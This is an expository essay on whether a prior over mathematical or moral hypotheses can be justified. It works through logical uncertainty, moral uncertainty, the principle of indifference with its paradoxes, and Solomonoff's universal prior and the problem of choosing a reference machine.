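# Can a prior over mathematical or moral possibilities be justified?

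## What a prior does, and why mathematics and morality are hard cases

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts from before taking some body of evidence into account. The term is used in Bayesian statistics and Bayesian epistemology, which trace their core ideas to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes and treat learning as the revision of probabilities when evidence arrives. Most Bayesians agree on how to revise probabilities but disagree about which ones to start from. Two people who revise flawlessly can still reach very different conclusions because they started from very different priors. Philosophers call the search for norms on priors "the problem of the priors".

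Much of the writing on this problem concerns empirical hypotheses, such as those about ravens, coins or the bending of starlight. But a person can also be unsure whether an unproved conjecture is true, or whether utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) is correct, and may want to assign probabilities to these too. In such cases it is much less clear what a good prior would look like, or how to show that it is good.

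### Credences and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard account, in which two norms govern credences. Probabilism requires that credences in a set of rival possibilities, one of which must hold, are never negative and add up to 1, and that the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Conditionalization requires that a person who receives new evidence reduce to zero their credence in every possibility the evidence excludes and scale up the rest by a common factor, so that if they thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another, they still do.

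The best-known argument for Probabilism is about betting. Suppose a woman has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay for bets accordingly. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 and collects $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call credences coherent if they don't leave a person open to one.

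Bayes' theorem follows from the two norms. Its form in odds is the easiest to use. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E given H) / P(E given not-H))

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on H after the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the ratio of two likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence assuming a given hypothesis is true.

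Suppose two people see evidence that is ten times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. One starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 1, or about 91%. The other starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and moves to 10 to 99, or about 9%. They have seen the same evidence, they agree about its strength, and neither has broken a norm, so the remaining gap comes entirely from their priors.

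More evidence narrows the gap between them. After a second independent piece of the same strength, the optimist is at 99% and the sceptic at about 50%. A third takes the sceptic to 91%, where the optimist was after the first. But this requires that evidence keep coming and that both people continue to agree about the factor of ten.

"Prior" in this sense is a relative term, since the posterior from one piece of evidence serves as the prior for the next. Philosophers also use the word for the starting point of this process, and arguments over the right prior are mostly about that starting point. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, finds several candidates for it, including the credences a person should have with no evidence, the credences she actually began with, and her standards for judging what evidence supports.

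### Subjective and objective Bayesians

Coherence permits very different responses to the same evidence. If someone has observed a hundred ravens, all black, her credence that the next one will be black may rise, stay the same or even fall, depending on her prior. All three responses are compatible with the two norms.

Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (Lin, 2025) defends a third approach, which sets norms for posteriors and works backwards to priors. One such norm, from the philosopher Abner Shimony, is that every hypothesis under serious consideration must be able to reach a posterior above one half on some possible evidence. This rules out a prior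 of zero for "all ravens are black", because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

The word "subjective" is ambiguous here. In *Varieties of Bayesianism*, Weisberg separates the claim that probabilities describe a person's state of mind from the claim that rationality leaves people much room to differ, and he uses "subjectivism" only for the second. A philosopher can hold that probabilities are degrees of belief and still think that only one set of them is reasonable.

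A privileged prior would be one that every rational reasoner had to adopt, whatever their starting point or purposes. Objective Bayesianism does not by itself imply that one exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prominent objective Bayesians such as Rudolf Carnap and Edwin Jaynes did not commit themselves to the view that each body of evidence permits exactly one response.

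In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Meacham (2013) calls that stronger commitment Evidential Uniqueness, the claim that for any body of evidence there is a single state of belief that anyone with that evidence should have. For Bayesians who begin with some initial credences, it amounts to two claims together: each agent has only one permissible prior, and the permissible priors are the same for all agents. The first could be true without the second if each person had exactly one permissible prior but those priors differed from person to person. Each person would then be rationally required to hold her own prior, though that prior would not be privileged.

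Meacham finds the general considerations on either side largely inconclusive, though he thinks it goes too far to accept every coherent prior. If all you know about an event is that it has a 50% chance of happening, your credence in it should be 0.5, and some coherent priors violate that principle. A broad range of priors still satisfies it. Uniqueness is a universal claim, so a single counterexample would refute it. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* explains that opponents therefore commonly look for one body of evidence and one proposition on which two attitudes are both rational.

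### Why mathematics is hard

One of the probability axioms gives every logical truth a probability of 1, because a logical truth holds in all the possibilities and credences in all the possibilities add up to 1. Applied to people, the axiom requires logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner is certain of every logical truth.

The demand covers much more than textbook tautologies. If one statement entails another, the second is true in every possibility where the first is, so it must be at least as probable. The value of a digit of pi that you have never checked follows by calculation from a series you may well accept, such as π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...). If you are certain of the series, you ought already to be certain of the digit, with credence 1 in the right value and 0 in the other nine.

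Corfield, in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, shows how odd this is. It is surely reasonable to prefer betting that the trillionth digit is between 0 and 8 over betting at the same odds that it is 9. Yet if the digit is 9, the second bet is better according to the probability axioms. The same axioms imply that a mathematician in 1950 should have been at least as confident of Fermat's Last Theorem as of the standard axioms of set theory, decades before Andrew Wiles proved it.

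The statistician Leonard Savage had already noticed the difficulty. A person risking money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking takes up Savage's example in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) and regards the problem as entirely general. The weakest position he describes allows a person to give some probability to anything she does not know, in a strict sense of "know", to be false. Someone can know one statement and know that it implies another, yet not know the second because she has never drawn the inference.

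The betting argument does not seem to rule this out. A person with a credence of 0.1 in each possible digit will lose money to someone who has done the calculation. But, as Corfield replies, she would also lose to someone with inside knowledge of the date of the next election, and nobody calls her irrational for that. She can fairly be blamed for betting when she could have got the answer by pressing a button, but the same criticism applies to anyone who neglects easily available information, whether it is about numbers or about the world.

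So there is a good case for recognising logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that logic or calculation settles but the reasoner has not worked out. It seems necessary in science too. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in general relativity when he worked out that it implied the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. He had made no new observation, and if he had been logically omniscient, the derivation would have taught him nothing.

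It is hard to know how much of the old framework still applies. Corfield imagines someone whose credence that 91 is prime is 0.6. Her credence that 7 × 13 is 91 should then be at most 0.4, but the axioms of a more forgiving theory may not require this until she notices the conflict. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski give a more extreme example. You assign 0.5 to each parity of the googolth digit of pi. One of the two is false, and in classical logic a falsehood implies everything, including that you will win a billion dollars. Your expected winnings therefore seem to be at least $500 million. The mistake is probably to take an impossibility seriously while drawing every consequence from it. A logical prior, one that gives weight to possibilities which calculation would rule out, needs some limit on the consequences that the reasoner draws, and researchers have constructed priors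 over arithmetic with this in mind.

Strict Probabilism gives someone certain of the axioms of arithmetic something very like a privileged prior over everything those axioms settle, with probability 1 for whatever they prove and 0 for whatever they refute. But this prior is useless, because we would have to do all the mathematics before we could write it down. If we relax the rules enough to allow a probability of 0.1 for an unchecked digit, the reason for choosing 0.1 over 0.3 has to come from something other than those rules.

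### Why morality is hard

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct, rather than about ordinary facts. The probability axioms constrain it too little. Neither utilitarianism nor its denial is a logical truth, so coherence alone allows almost any credence in utilitarianism. Meacham lists "should you be a Utilitarian?" with jury verdicts and belief in God among the questions on which people may feel that more than one answer is reasonable. That feeling is weak evidence on its own, but it gives anyone who proposes a privileged prior over moral theories something to explain. Philosophers disagree about where moral credences should come from.

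Disagreement over priors would be tolerable if evidence could reduce it, as it did for the optimist and the sceptic because they agreed about the likelihoods. In many scientific cases, the hypotheses determine the likelihoods, so people with very different priors can agree on them. For example, if one hypothesis is that a coin has a 0.4 chance of landing heads and the other is that it has a 0.6 chance, then a head is 1.5 times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first.

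A moral theory gives no such number. Many people think that a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Suppose one person considers this reaction ten times likelier if utilitarianism is false than if it is true. Another thinks evolution and upbringing would have produced it either way, so it is equally likely in both cases. If both start with a credence of 50% in utilitarianism, the first drops to about 9% and the second stays at 50%. After another independent case that they treat in the same way, the first drops to about 1% and the second is still at 50%.

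This difficulty also affects the prior, because likelihoods are conditional credences that a person holds before the evidence arrives. If "prior" means a set of standards for judging evidence, then a dispute about whether moral intuitions count as evidence is a dispute about the prior.

One familiar response is reflective equilibrium, the method of looking for reasonably simple general norms that fit our considered judgments about particular cases. Some philosophers regard it as the ultimate way to argue for norms of any kind, in ethics or in epistemology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of the Bayesian norms that uses this method. It may well be the best method available, but it gives weight to particular judgments from the outset, and the second person in the surgeon example doubts that we should.

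### Permitted, required and useful

Asking whether a prior "can be justified" conflates three questions: whether it is permitted, whether it is required, and whether it is useful. A prior is permitted if holding it breaks no norm of rationality, and required if holding any other prior would break one. It is useful for a reasoner if she does better by working from it, given her purposes, time and computing power.

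Whether a prior is permitted, required or useful are separate questions, and the answers often differ. Subjective Bayesians permit a prior on which seeing black ravens quickly raises confidence that all ravens are black, and also one on which it does so slowly, but they require neither. A credence of 0.1 in each value of an unchecked digit of pi is useful to nearly everyone, although the standard axioms forbid it. Lin notes that one of the most often used priors in statistics spreads credence uniformly over all the possible biases of a coin, which gives each exact bias a probability of zero. Some philosophers accept a norm called Regularity, which prohibits giving zero to anything consistent with the evidence. Lin takes the prior's usefulness as a reason to doubt the norm, at least where credences are ordinary real numbers.

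Defenders of logical omniscience can appeal to the same gap. Some Bayesians read Probabilism as a description of ideal credences, and treat what a limited person should do as a further question. On this reading, the fact that nobody can meet the ideal doesn't refute it, but the ideal gives little help to someone who has to bet before finishing the calculation.

Usefulness is the most modest of the three standards and seems the easiest to establish, but predicting that a prior will serve someone well means estimating what will happen if she relies on it, and that estimate uses probabilities of its own. For the digits of pi, a direct check partly avoids this problem: anyone can assign 0.1 to each value, compute a few million digits and count how often each value occurs. Nobody can check a prior over moral theories this way, because there is no agreed list of answers to count against.

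## Equal probabilities for every possibility

The oldest proposal for choosing a prior is to list the possibilities and give each the same probability. If a prize is behind one of three doors and nothing you know favours any of them, each door gets 1/3. Pierre-Simon Laplace based his account of probability on such "equally possible" cases in the early nineteenth century. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had serious doubts about the idea, named it the principle of indifference in 1921. In his formulation, alternatives are equally probable relative to what we know if we know of no reason to assert one rather than another.

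Such a principle could supply a privileged prior, since everyone in the same state of ignorance would assign the same probabilities. It would also apply to conjectures and moral theories as easily as to doors, because it requires only a list of possibilities. But there is usually more than one way to list the possibilities, and the probabilities depend on which list is used.

### Maximum entropy

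The principle of indifference covers only cases where nothing you know separates the possibilities. In 1968 Jaynes championed a generalisation for cases of partial knowledge, called maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂, ... is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...)

and it is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread. With logarithms to base 2, a 50–50 split between two possibilities has an entropy of 1, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47. The rule is to take all the assignments that fit your background knowledge and choose the one with the highest entropy.

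Suppose you know only that an unknown digit has an 80% chance of being even. Many probability assignments fit, including one that puts the whole 80% on the digit 4. Maximum entropy gives 16% to each even digit and 4% to each odd one. If you know nothing beyond the list of ten digits, it gives 10% to each, as the principle of indifference does.

Equal probabilities can't add up to one over an endless list, such as the whole numbers. If every number gets the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if every number gets zero, the total is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that maximum entropy then needs a further constraint from outside, and that there is no general theory of which one to impose.

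### The cube factory

The best-known illustration of the problem with lists comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot? If we spread probability evenly over length, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot side has a face area of 1/4 of a square foot and a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot. Since the possible areas and volumes also range from 0 to 1, the answer is 1/4 if we spread probability evenly over area and 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volume.

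These are three descriptions of one event, and we know equally little under each. More generally, spreading probability evenly over the k-th power of the length gives (1/2)^k, so we can get any answer strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing k.

Short lists can produce the same conflict. Norton's *Problems for Probability* uses Keynes's example of a book whose cover you haven't seen. You have no more reason to think it is red than not red, so red gets probability 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2, so the three probabilities add up to 3/2, although the total can't exceed 1.

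### Digits of pi

An unchecked decimal digit of pi has ten possible values, and indifference gives 1/10 to each. Five of the values are even, so "even" gets 1/2, the same as if we treated odd and even as the two possibilities. But if we treat "3" and "not 3" as the two possibilities, 3 gets 1/2 instead of 1/10.

Most people would say that the ten-way division is obviously right. One reason is symmetry, since someone who hasn't done the calculation knows nothing that favours 3 over 7. But the symmetry is only in what she knows, because the arithmetic already determines the digit.

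The other reason is the record of computed digits. Each value appears between 99,500 and 100,400 times in the first million decimals, and 49.97% of the digits are even. Nobody has proved that the ten values occur equally often in the long run, but the count is good evidence for anyone who expects the later digits to resemble the earlier ones.

Symmetry and the record happen to agree, but they could have disagreed. Suppose a fifth of the first million digits had been 3s. Someone who goes by the record would then give a probability of about 1/5 to the next digit being a 3. Someone who applied indifference to whole sequences of digits, making every possible sequence equally likely, would still say 1/10, because exactly a tenth of the sequences that begin with those million digits have a 3 next. She would say 1/10 even if all million digits had been 3s, because her prior makes it impossible to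 learn from the record.

Carnap proposed a family of rules that includes both kinds of reasoner. If s digits have been checked and n of them were 3s, the probability that the next is a 3 is

(n + λ/10) / (s + λ)

where λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reasoner holds to the even split. With λ = 10 and 200,000 threes in a million digits, the result is almost exactly 0.2. As λ grows without limit, the result returns to 0.1. Critics object that any particular λ looks arbitrary, which is awkward for a theory that was supposed to make probability a matter of logic.

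For moderate values of λ, the starting probability soon stops mattering. Someone who began by giving 3 a probability of 1/2 would be very close to 1/10 after the actual million digits. The estimate then depends mostly on the observed digits, but only for people who treat checked and unchecked digits alike, which is also a symmetry assumption. A prior that expects the first million digits to be evenly mixed and all the rest to be 3s fits the record just as well, so the count alone doesn't exclude it, although it would be foolish to bet on.

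### A single conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 plus 7. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. If the only two possibilities are that it is true or false, indifference gives each a probability of 1/2.

The weaker claim that the conjecture holds for every even number up to 10^100 is also unproved, so by the same reasoning it gets 1/2. But the full conjecture implies the weaker claim. If both have probability 1/2, no probability is left for the case where the weaker claim is true and the conjecture fails for some larger number. A person with this prior who learned that the conjecture holds up to 10^100 would have to become certain that it holds for every even number.

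We could avoid this by listing three possibilities: the conjecture first fails at or below 10^100, it first fails above 10^100, or it never fails. The conjecture then gets a probability of 1/3. We could also list the possibilities by the size of the smallest counterexample, but that list is infinite, so we can't give every possibility on it the same probability.

Hasse's *In principle determination of generic priors* (2018) gives an argument for 1/2 that doesn't rest on ignorance alone. Swapping a basic proposition for its negation throughout an argument never changes whether the argument is valid. Hasse infers that, before any substantive assumptions, a basic proposition and its negation must be equally plausible, so each gets 1/2. In his system, however, two unrelated basic propositions are jointly true with probability 1/4 and three with probability 1/8, so a claim's probability depends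 on whether we write it as one basic proposition or as several joined together. He also sets aside universal claims, such as "all ravens are black", and Goldbach's conjecture is one of these. The conjecture isn't interchangeable with its negation either, since one counterexample would refute it but no number of successful checks would prove it.

The record helps less than it did with pi. Computer searches have confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, which is about 2 × 10^18 cases. If we spread probability evenly over the unknown success rate, we get Laplace's rule that after N successes in a row, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). By this rule, the next even number is almost certain to pass. But if we apply the rule repeatedly, the probability that the next 2 × 10^18 cases all pass is only about 1/2, and the probability that every case passes is zero. Carnap's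 rules have the same consequence for any λ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they assign zero probability to a generalisation about infinitely many things, however much finite evidence supports it.

The principle of indifference can give Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 0, depending on which possibilities we treat as equally likely. A digit of pi has ten possible values, and someone who hasn't calculated it has no reason to favor any of them. They also have a long series of similar cases for comparison. A single conjecture has no such set of interchangeable alternatives.

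### Counting moral theories

Suppose a person takes two moral theories seriously, one utilitarian and one deontological. A deontological theory holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce the best results. The principle of indifference assigns each theory a probability of 1/2.

She then reads more about utilitarianism and learns that some versions judge each act by its results, while others judge the general rules that people follow. Some aim at the greatest total well-being and others at the highest average. Combining these two distinctions gives four utilitarian theories. With the deontological theory there are now five, so each gets 1/5 and utilitarianism as a whole gets 4/5. The odds in its favour have gone from even to 4 to 1, although she has heard no argument for it. If she now discovers four versions of deontology, the odds return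 to even.

If we gave every moral theory equal probability and counted each version of utilitarianism separately, utilitarianism would become more credible when its supporters disagreed among themselves, which would be odd. Terrence Fine made the general point in 1973. If we are truly ignorant about some alternatives, we are equally ignorant about their subdivisions and combinations, yet the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on which of these we apply it to.

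The cube factory problem also arises for moral theories. Suppose someone is sure only that the suffering of somewhere between one and ten chickens matters as much as the comparable suffering of one person. If she spreads probability evenly over the number of chickens, the chance that five or fewer are enough is 4/9. But she could equally ask how much one chicken counts relative to a person, which is somewhere between 0.1 and 1. "Five or fewer" then means a weight of at least 0.2, and spreading probability evenly over the weight gives this same possibility a probability of 8/9.

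### Is there a right way to divide?

Norton uses a pair of coins on display to challenge the natural reply that we should always use the finest division. If the possibilities are no heads, one head and two heads, each gets 1/3. If we distinguish the coins, there are four possibilities with 1/4 each, and "one head" gets 1/2. Anyone who has studied coin tossing will prefer the second answer, but Norton points out that this is because they know fair tosses are independent. That may not hold for these coins, which a collector may have arranged to show one head and one tail.

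Physics has cases like this. Take two particles, each of which can be in either of two equally available states. If they are photons, "one in each state" counts as a single possibility and has probability 1/3. Counting four possibilities, as we would for two tossed coins, is not correct for any known particles. Physicists could not have found this out by reflecting on their ignorance, since electrons require yet another count. Jaynes is right that the principle has led to important successes in physics, but experiments showed which divisions worked, and no experiment can do this for moral theories.

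Often there is no finest division. A length can always be divided further, and so can a moral theory. Total utilitarianism, for example, can be divided into theories on which well-being is pleasure and theories on which it is getting what one wants, and each of these can be divided again.

We might instead divide probability equally between families of theories and then within each family. Utilitarianism and deontology would get 1/2 each, the four utilitarian theories would get 1/8 each, and discovering more versions would no longer move probability between families. Carnap's preferred prior works similarly. For three objects that may or may not have some property, he gave equal probability to each possible number that have it (none, one, two or three), then divided each share equally among the arrangements with that number. Unlike a prior that gives all eight arrangements equal probability,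 this one allows learning, since finding that one object has the property raises the probability that another does from 1/2 to 2/3. He defended the choice as simple and natural.

But somebody has to decide what the families are. If we add virtue ethics, which puts good character first, as a third family, utilitarianism's probability drops to 1/3. We could also group our five theories by whether they allow the surgeon to kill one patient to save five. Suppose the two utilitarian theories that judge individual acts allow it, while the deontological theory and the two utilitarian theories that judge rules forbid it. If we divide the probability equally between the two groups, and then equally among the theories in each group, utilitarianism gets 1/2 plus two thirds of 1/2, or 5/6.

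### Jaynes's symmetries

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argues that we should be indifferent between problems rather than between events. On his view, when two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, we should assign the same probabilities in both.

His main example is a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, 1/3 if we use the angle at which it meets the circle, and 1/4 if we use the position of its midpoint within the circle.

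Jaynes observes that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or location, so the definite answer, if there is one, can't depend on them. He pictures long straws landing on a floor and looks for the probability density of the chord's midpoint at a distance r from the centre. The distribution must be the same for a smaller circle with the same centre, which leaves only densities proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q and excludes the answer 1/3. It must also be the same for a circle shifted sideways, which requires q to be 1. This excludes 1/4, where q is 2, and leaves only 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then threw straws at a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

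*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows that the same three symmetries (rotation, scale and position) can yield any of Bertrand's answers, depending on how we suppose that someone selects the chord. Drory argues that Jaynes's mathematics describes the throwing of straws, which is why thrown straws match it. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly objects that Jaynes needs a single line to cut several circles at once. Straws do this, but Bertrand's question doesn't require it.

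Jaynes also admits that he can't solve a puzzle about wine and water, in which we know that a mixture is at least half wine and must find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. He suspects that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could respect all the symmetries. The chickens present a similar difficulty, since we can invert that ratio too. For the cubes, the only density that treats length, area and volume alike is proportional to 1/x. Its integral from 0 to 1 is infinite, so it can't be a probability distribution.

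Jaynes's method suits the digits of pi fairly well if we ignore what a calculation would show. A person who hasn't calculated the digits faces the same problem after we exchange the labels 3 and 7. A similar exchange is hard to find for utilitarianism and deontology. We know what each theory recommends and what people have said for and against it, so exchanging them gives us a different problem.

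### Does calling cases symmetric assume the answer?

Even when everyone agrees on how to divide the possibilities, we can ask what justifies giving them equal probabilities. We almost never lack evidence entirely. More often we judge that the evidence is balanced, which most obviously means that the possibilities are equally probable given the evidence. On that reading, the principle tells us to assign equal probabilities where we have already judged the probabilities equal.

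Briggs (2018) argues in *On the Non-Arbitrary Assignment of Equi-Probable Priors* that "I have no reason to think it true or false" adds nothing to "it may be true or false", which implies only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. He prefers the statistical syllogism, which he takes as an axiom. For example, if exactly one of a coin's two sides is heads, and all we know is that we will see one of the sides, the probability of heads is 1/2. The same rule gives a probability of 1/10 that an unknown digit of pi is 3, since 3 is one of ten possible values. But it also gives utilitarianism a probability of 4/5 if four of the five theories on the list are utilitarian, so we still have to choose a list.

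The assumption is easier to see for a continuous quantity. Shackel shows that we can't be indifferent over a continuous range until we have a measure, a rule for which portions of the range count as equal in size. Van Fraassen had already concluded from this that if the problem tells us which quantity to treat as uniform, we no longer need the principle. Being indifferent between the measures themselves doesn't help, because the result depends on which measures we include. For the cube factory, averaging over length, area and volume gives 7/24, or about 0.29, but adding the fourth power lowers it to about 0.23. To average over all possible measures, we would need a measure on the measures, which raises the same problem.

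No assignment of probabilities is equal under every description of the possibilities. For example, giving 1/2 to utilitarianism treats two families of theories equally but five individual theories unequally. This undermines the defenders' reply that an equal assignment claims no knowledge, whereas an unequal one would claim some. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz says the tricky part is explaining which similarities between propositions justify giving them equal probability. Weighting possibilities by their simplicity is one attempt to explain this.

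Norton accepts the principle's idea that we shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason, but denies that probabilities can always express this. He suggests that in complete ignorance, every claim that logic leaves open has the same degree of support, including a claim that is true if either of two others is. When two coins are tossed, "one head" then has no more support than "heads on the first coin and tails on the second", although it can be true in two ways. On this view, utilitarianism would not gain support by having more versions than other moral theories. But these degrees of support don't add up as probabilities must, so they can't serve as a prior in Bayes' theorem. Others keep probabilities but use a set of priors instead of one.

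## Simplicity and the choice of language

We could give simpler hypotheses more probability instead of giving every hypothesis the same amount. This preference for simplicity is called Occam's razor. It has an advantage over the principle of indifference, because unequal probabilities can add up to 1 over an infinite list of hypotheses, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do.

To apply the razor, we need a way to measure simplicity. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, building on Carnap's work, proposed using the length of the computer programs that produce a hypothesis's predictions. His universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Program length is a definite number only once we have chosen a programming language.

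### Building the universal prior

Solomonoff's theory concerns sequences of bits, which are 0s and 1s. We can encode many kinds of observation this way, for instance by writing 1 for each black raven and 0 for each raven of another colour.

We first choose a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can run. The choice is much like that of a programming language. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and can't erase what it has printed.

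Each program is a hypothesis about the sequence. A program that prints 1s forever corresponds to "all ravens are black". A program of length ℓ gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability that ℓ tosses of a fair coin would produce it. A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

Finally, to get the prior probability of a sequence x, we add up the weights of all the programs that print it:

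M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p whose output begins with x

The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would not have printed x if cut off any earlier. Otherwise we would count the same program again for every string of irrelevant bits added to its end. A sequence can be probable because a short program prints it or because many programs do.

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives an example in Python, where printing 0s forever takes a two-line program and printing ten 0s and then endless 1s takes six lines. If these programs were 12 and 20 bits long and were the only ones that fitted the first ten 0s, the odds on another 0 would be 2^8, or 256, to 1.

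Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing any more, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than 1. We can rescale them to add up to 1, but there is more than one way to do it.

Laplace's rule and Carnap's rules gave zero probability to the claim that every even number passes Goldbach's test. The universal prior gives it a positive probability. If we write 1 for each number that passes, the claim corresponds to an endless sequence of 1s, and a program that prints this sequence has a positive weight. The claim's probability rises towards 1 as more numbers pass.

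Splitting a hypothesis into versions also leaves its total probability unchanged. A hypothesis that takes n bits to state gets probability 2^(−n). If it has four versions, specifying one of them takes two more bits, so each version gets 2^(−n−2) and the four together get 2^(−n).

### The invariance theorem

The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every sequence x,

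K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof relies on U being universal, which means that it can imitate V after reading a suitable piece of code, called a compiler. If we put this compiler in front of V's shortest program for x, we get a program for x that runs on U. The constant c is the length of the compiler, so it doesn't depend on x. The same argument works with the machines swapped, so the lengths of their shortest programs for x never differ by more than a fixed amount. The two machines' probabilities for any sequence therefore differ by at most a fixed factor. *Law without law*, a 2017 paper on algorithmic information theory, explains that researchers in the field use such results to justify choosing an arbitrary universal machine.

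But a fixed amount can still be large. Suppose two hypotheses each take 100 bits to state on one machine, so their prior odds are even if we count only the shortest programs. On another machine, the first still takes 100 bits but the second takes 120, a difference of only about two and a half characters of ordinary computer text. The odds are now 2^20 to 1, or about a million to 1, in favor of the first. It would take six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, to make the odds about even again.

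In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives a more extreme example. If a sequence s records the results of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, because it can do everything the first can, but it gives s a probability greater than 1/2.

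Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two machines first and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero. But if we fix a sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference between its two complexities can be as large as we like.

The choice of machine therefore brings back an old puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if already observed and blue if not. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one. Neth notes that simplicity, which might seem a reason to prefer "all emeralds are green," depends on which operations a language treats as basic. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, a run of 0s that switches to 1s is simpler than a run of 0s that continues.

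### Does the constant matter in the long run?

Defenders of the universal prior reply that these differences disappear as evidence accumulates. Their case is strongest when we look at the total loss from choosing the wrong machine. Suppose a predictor's loss is −log₂ p bits each time it gave probability p to what then happened. The loss is one bit if p was 1/2 and zero if p was 1. If a compiler of length c lets U imitate V, then the total loss of the predictor that uses U never exceeds that of the predictor that uses V by more than c bits, however long the sequence.

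When c is 20, the extra loss is no more than that of guessing twenty coin tosses, which hardly matters over a million observations. Neth also describes a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics which implies that people with different universal priors should be certain that their predictions will converge. They can be certain of this even though their predictions never converge on some sequences, because a prior can give probability zero to something possible.

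This is a good defence for someone who will make many predictions and cares about the total. But the bound doesn't limit when the losses occur. A predictor could use up almost the whole 20 bits on two predictions, by giving a probability of 0.1% to what happened each time. If those were the two predictions that mattered, a small average loss wouldn't help. For a machine built to favour one particular million-bit sequence, c can be about a million, so the bound only helps over much longer sequences. However many green emeralds we have seen, there is still a universal machine on which the next one is probably blue.

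### Looking for a natural machine

We could avoid all this if one machine were the natural one to use. Müller (2010) tried to pick out natural machines mathematically, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. In his example, the strange machine can imitate the ordinary one if we put a 1 in front of the program, but the ordinary machine can imitate the strange one only if we supply all million bits of s.

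He therefore imagined a random walk among the universal machines. After reading a bit, a machine may process the rest of its input differently from the original, so we can treat it as a new machine. At each step, a coin toss supplies the next bit, unless only one of the two bits leads to another universal machine. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started, that share could serve as the machine's probability. We could then average over machines instead of choosing one.

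Müller proved that there are no such shares. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least about that chance of following it forever and never returning.

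For some smaller collections of machines, the walk does settle down. But we then have to choose a collection. If we take one that works and relabel all its outputs, for instance by exchanging 0s and 1s, we get another that works equally well.

Müller concludes that every attempt of this sort must fail. Suppose we want to assign a complexity to the state of a box of gas. We could encode the particles' positions before their velocities, or the reverse, and each code may give a different answer. If we treat all such codes alike, infinitely many strings must have the same probability, which is impossible for the same reason that we can't spread probability evenly over the whole numbers. His general conclusion is less secure than his theorem, since someone could insist that a few codes are more natural than the rest, though they would need a reason from outside the mathematics.

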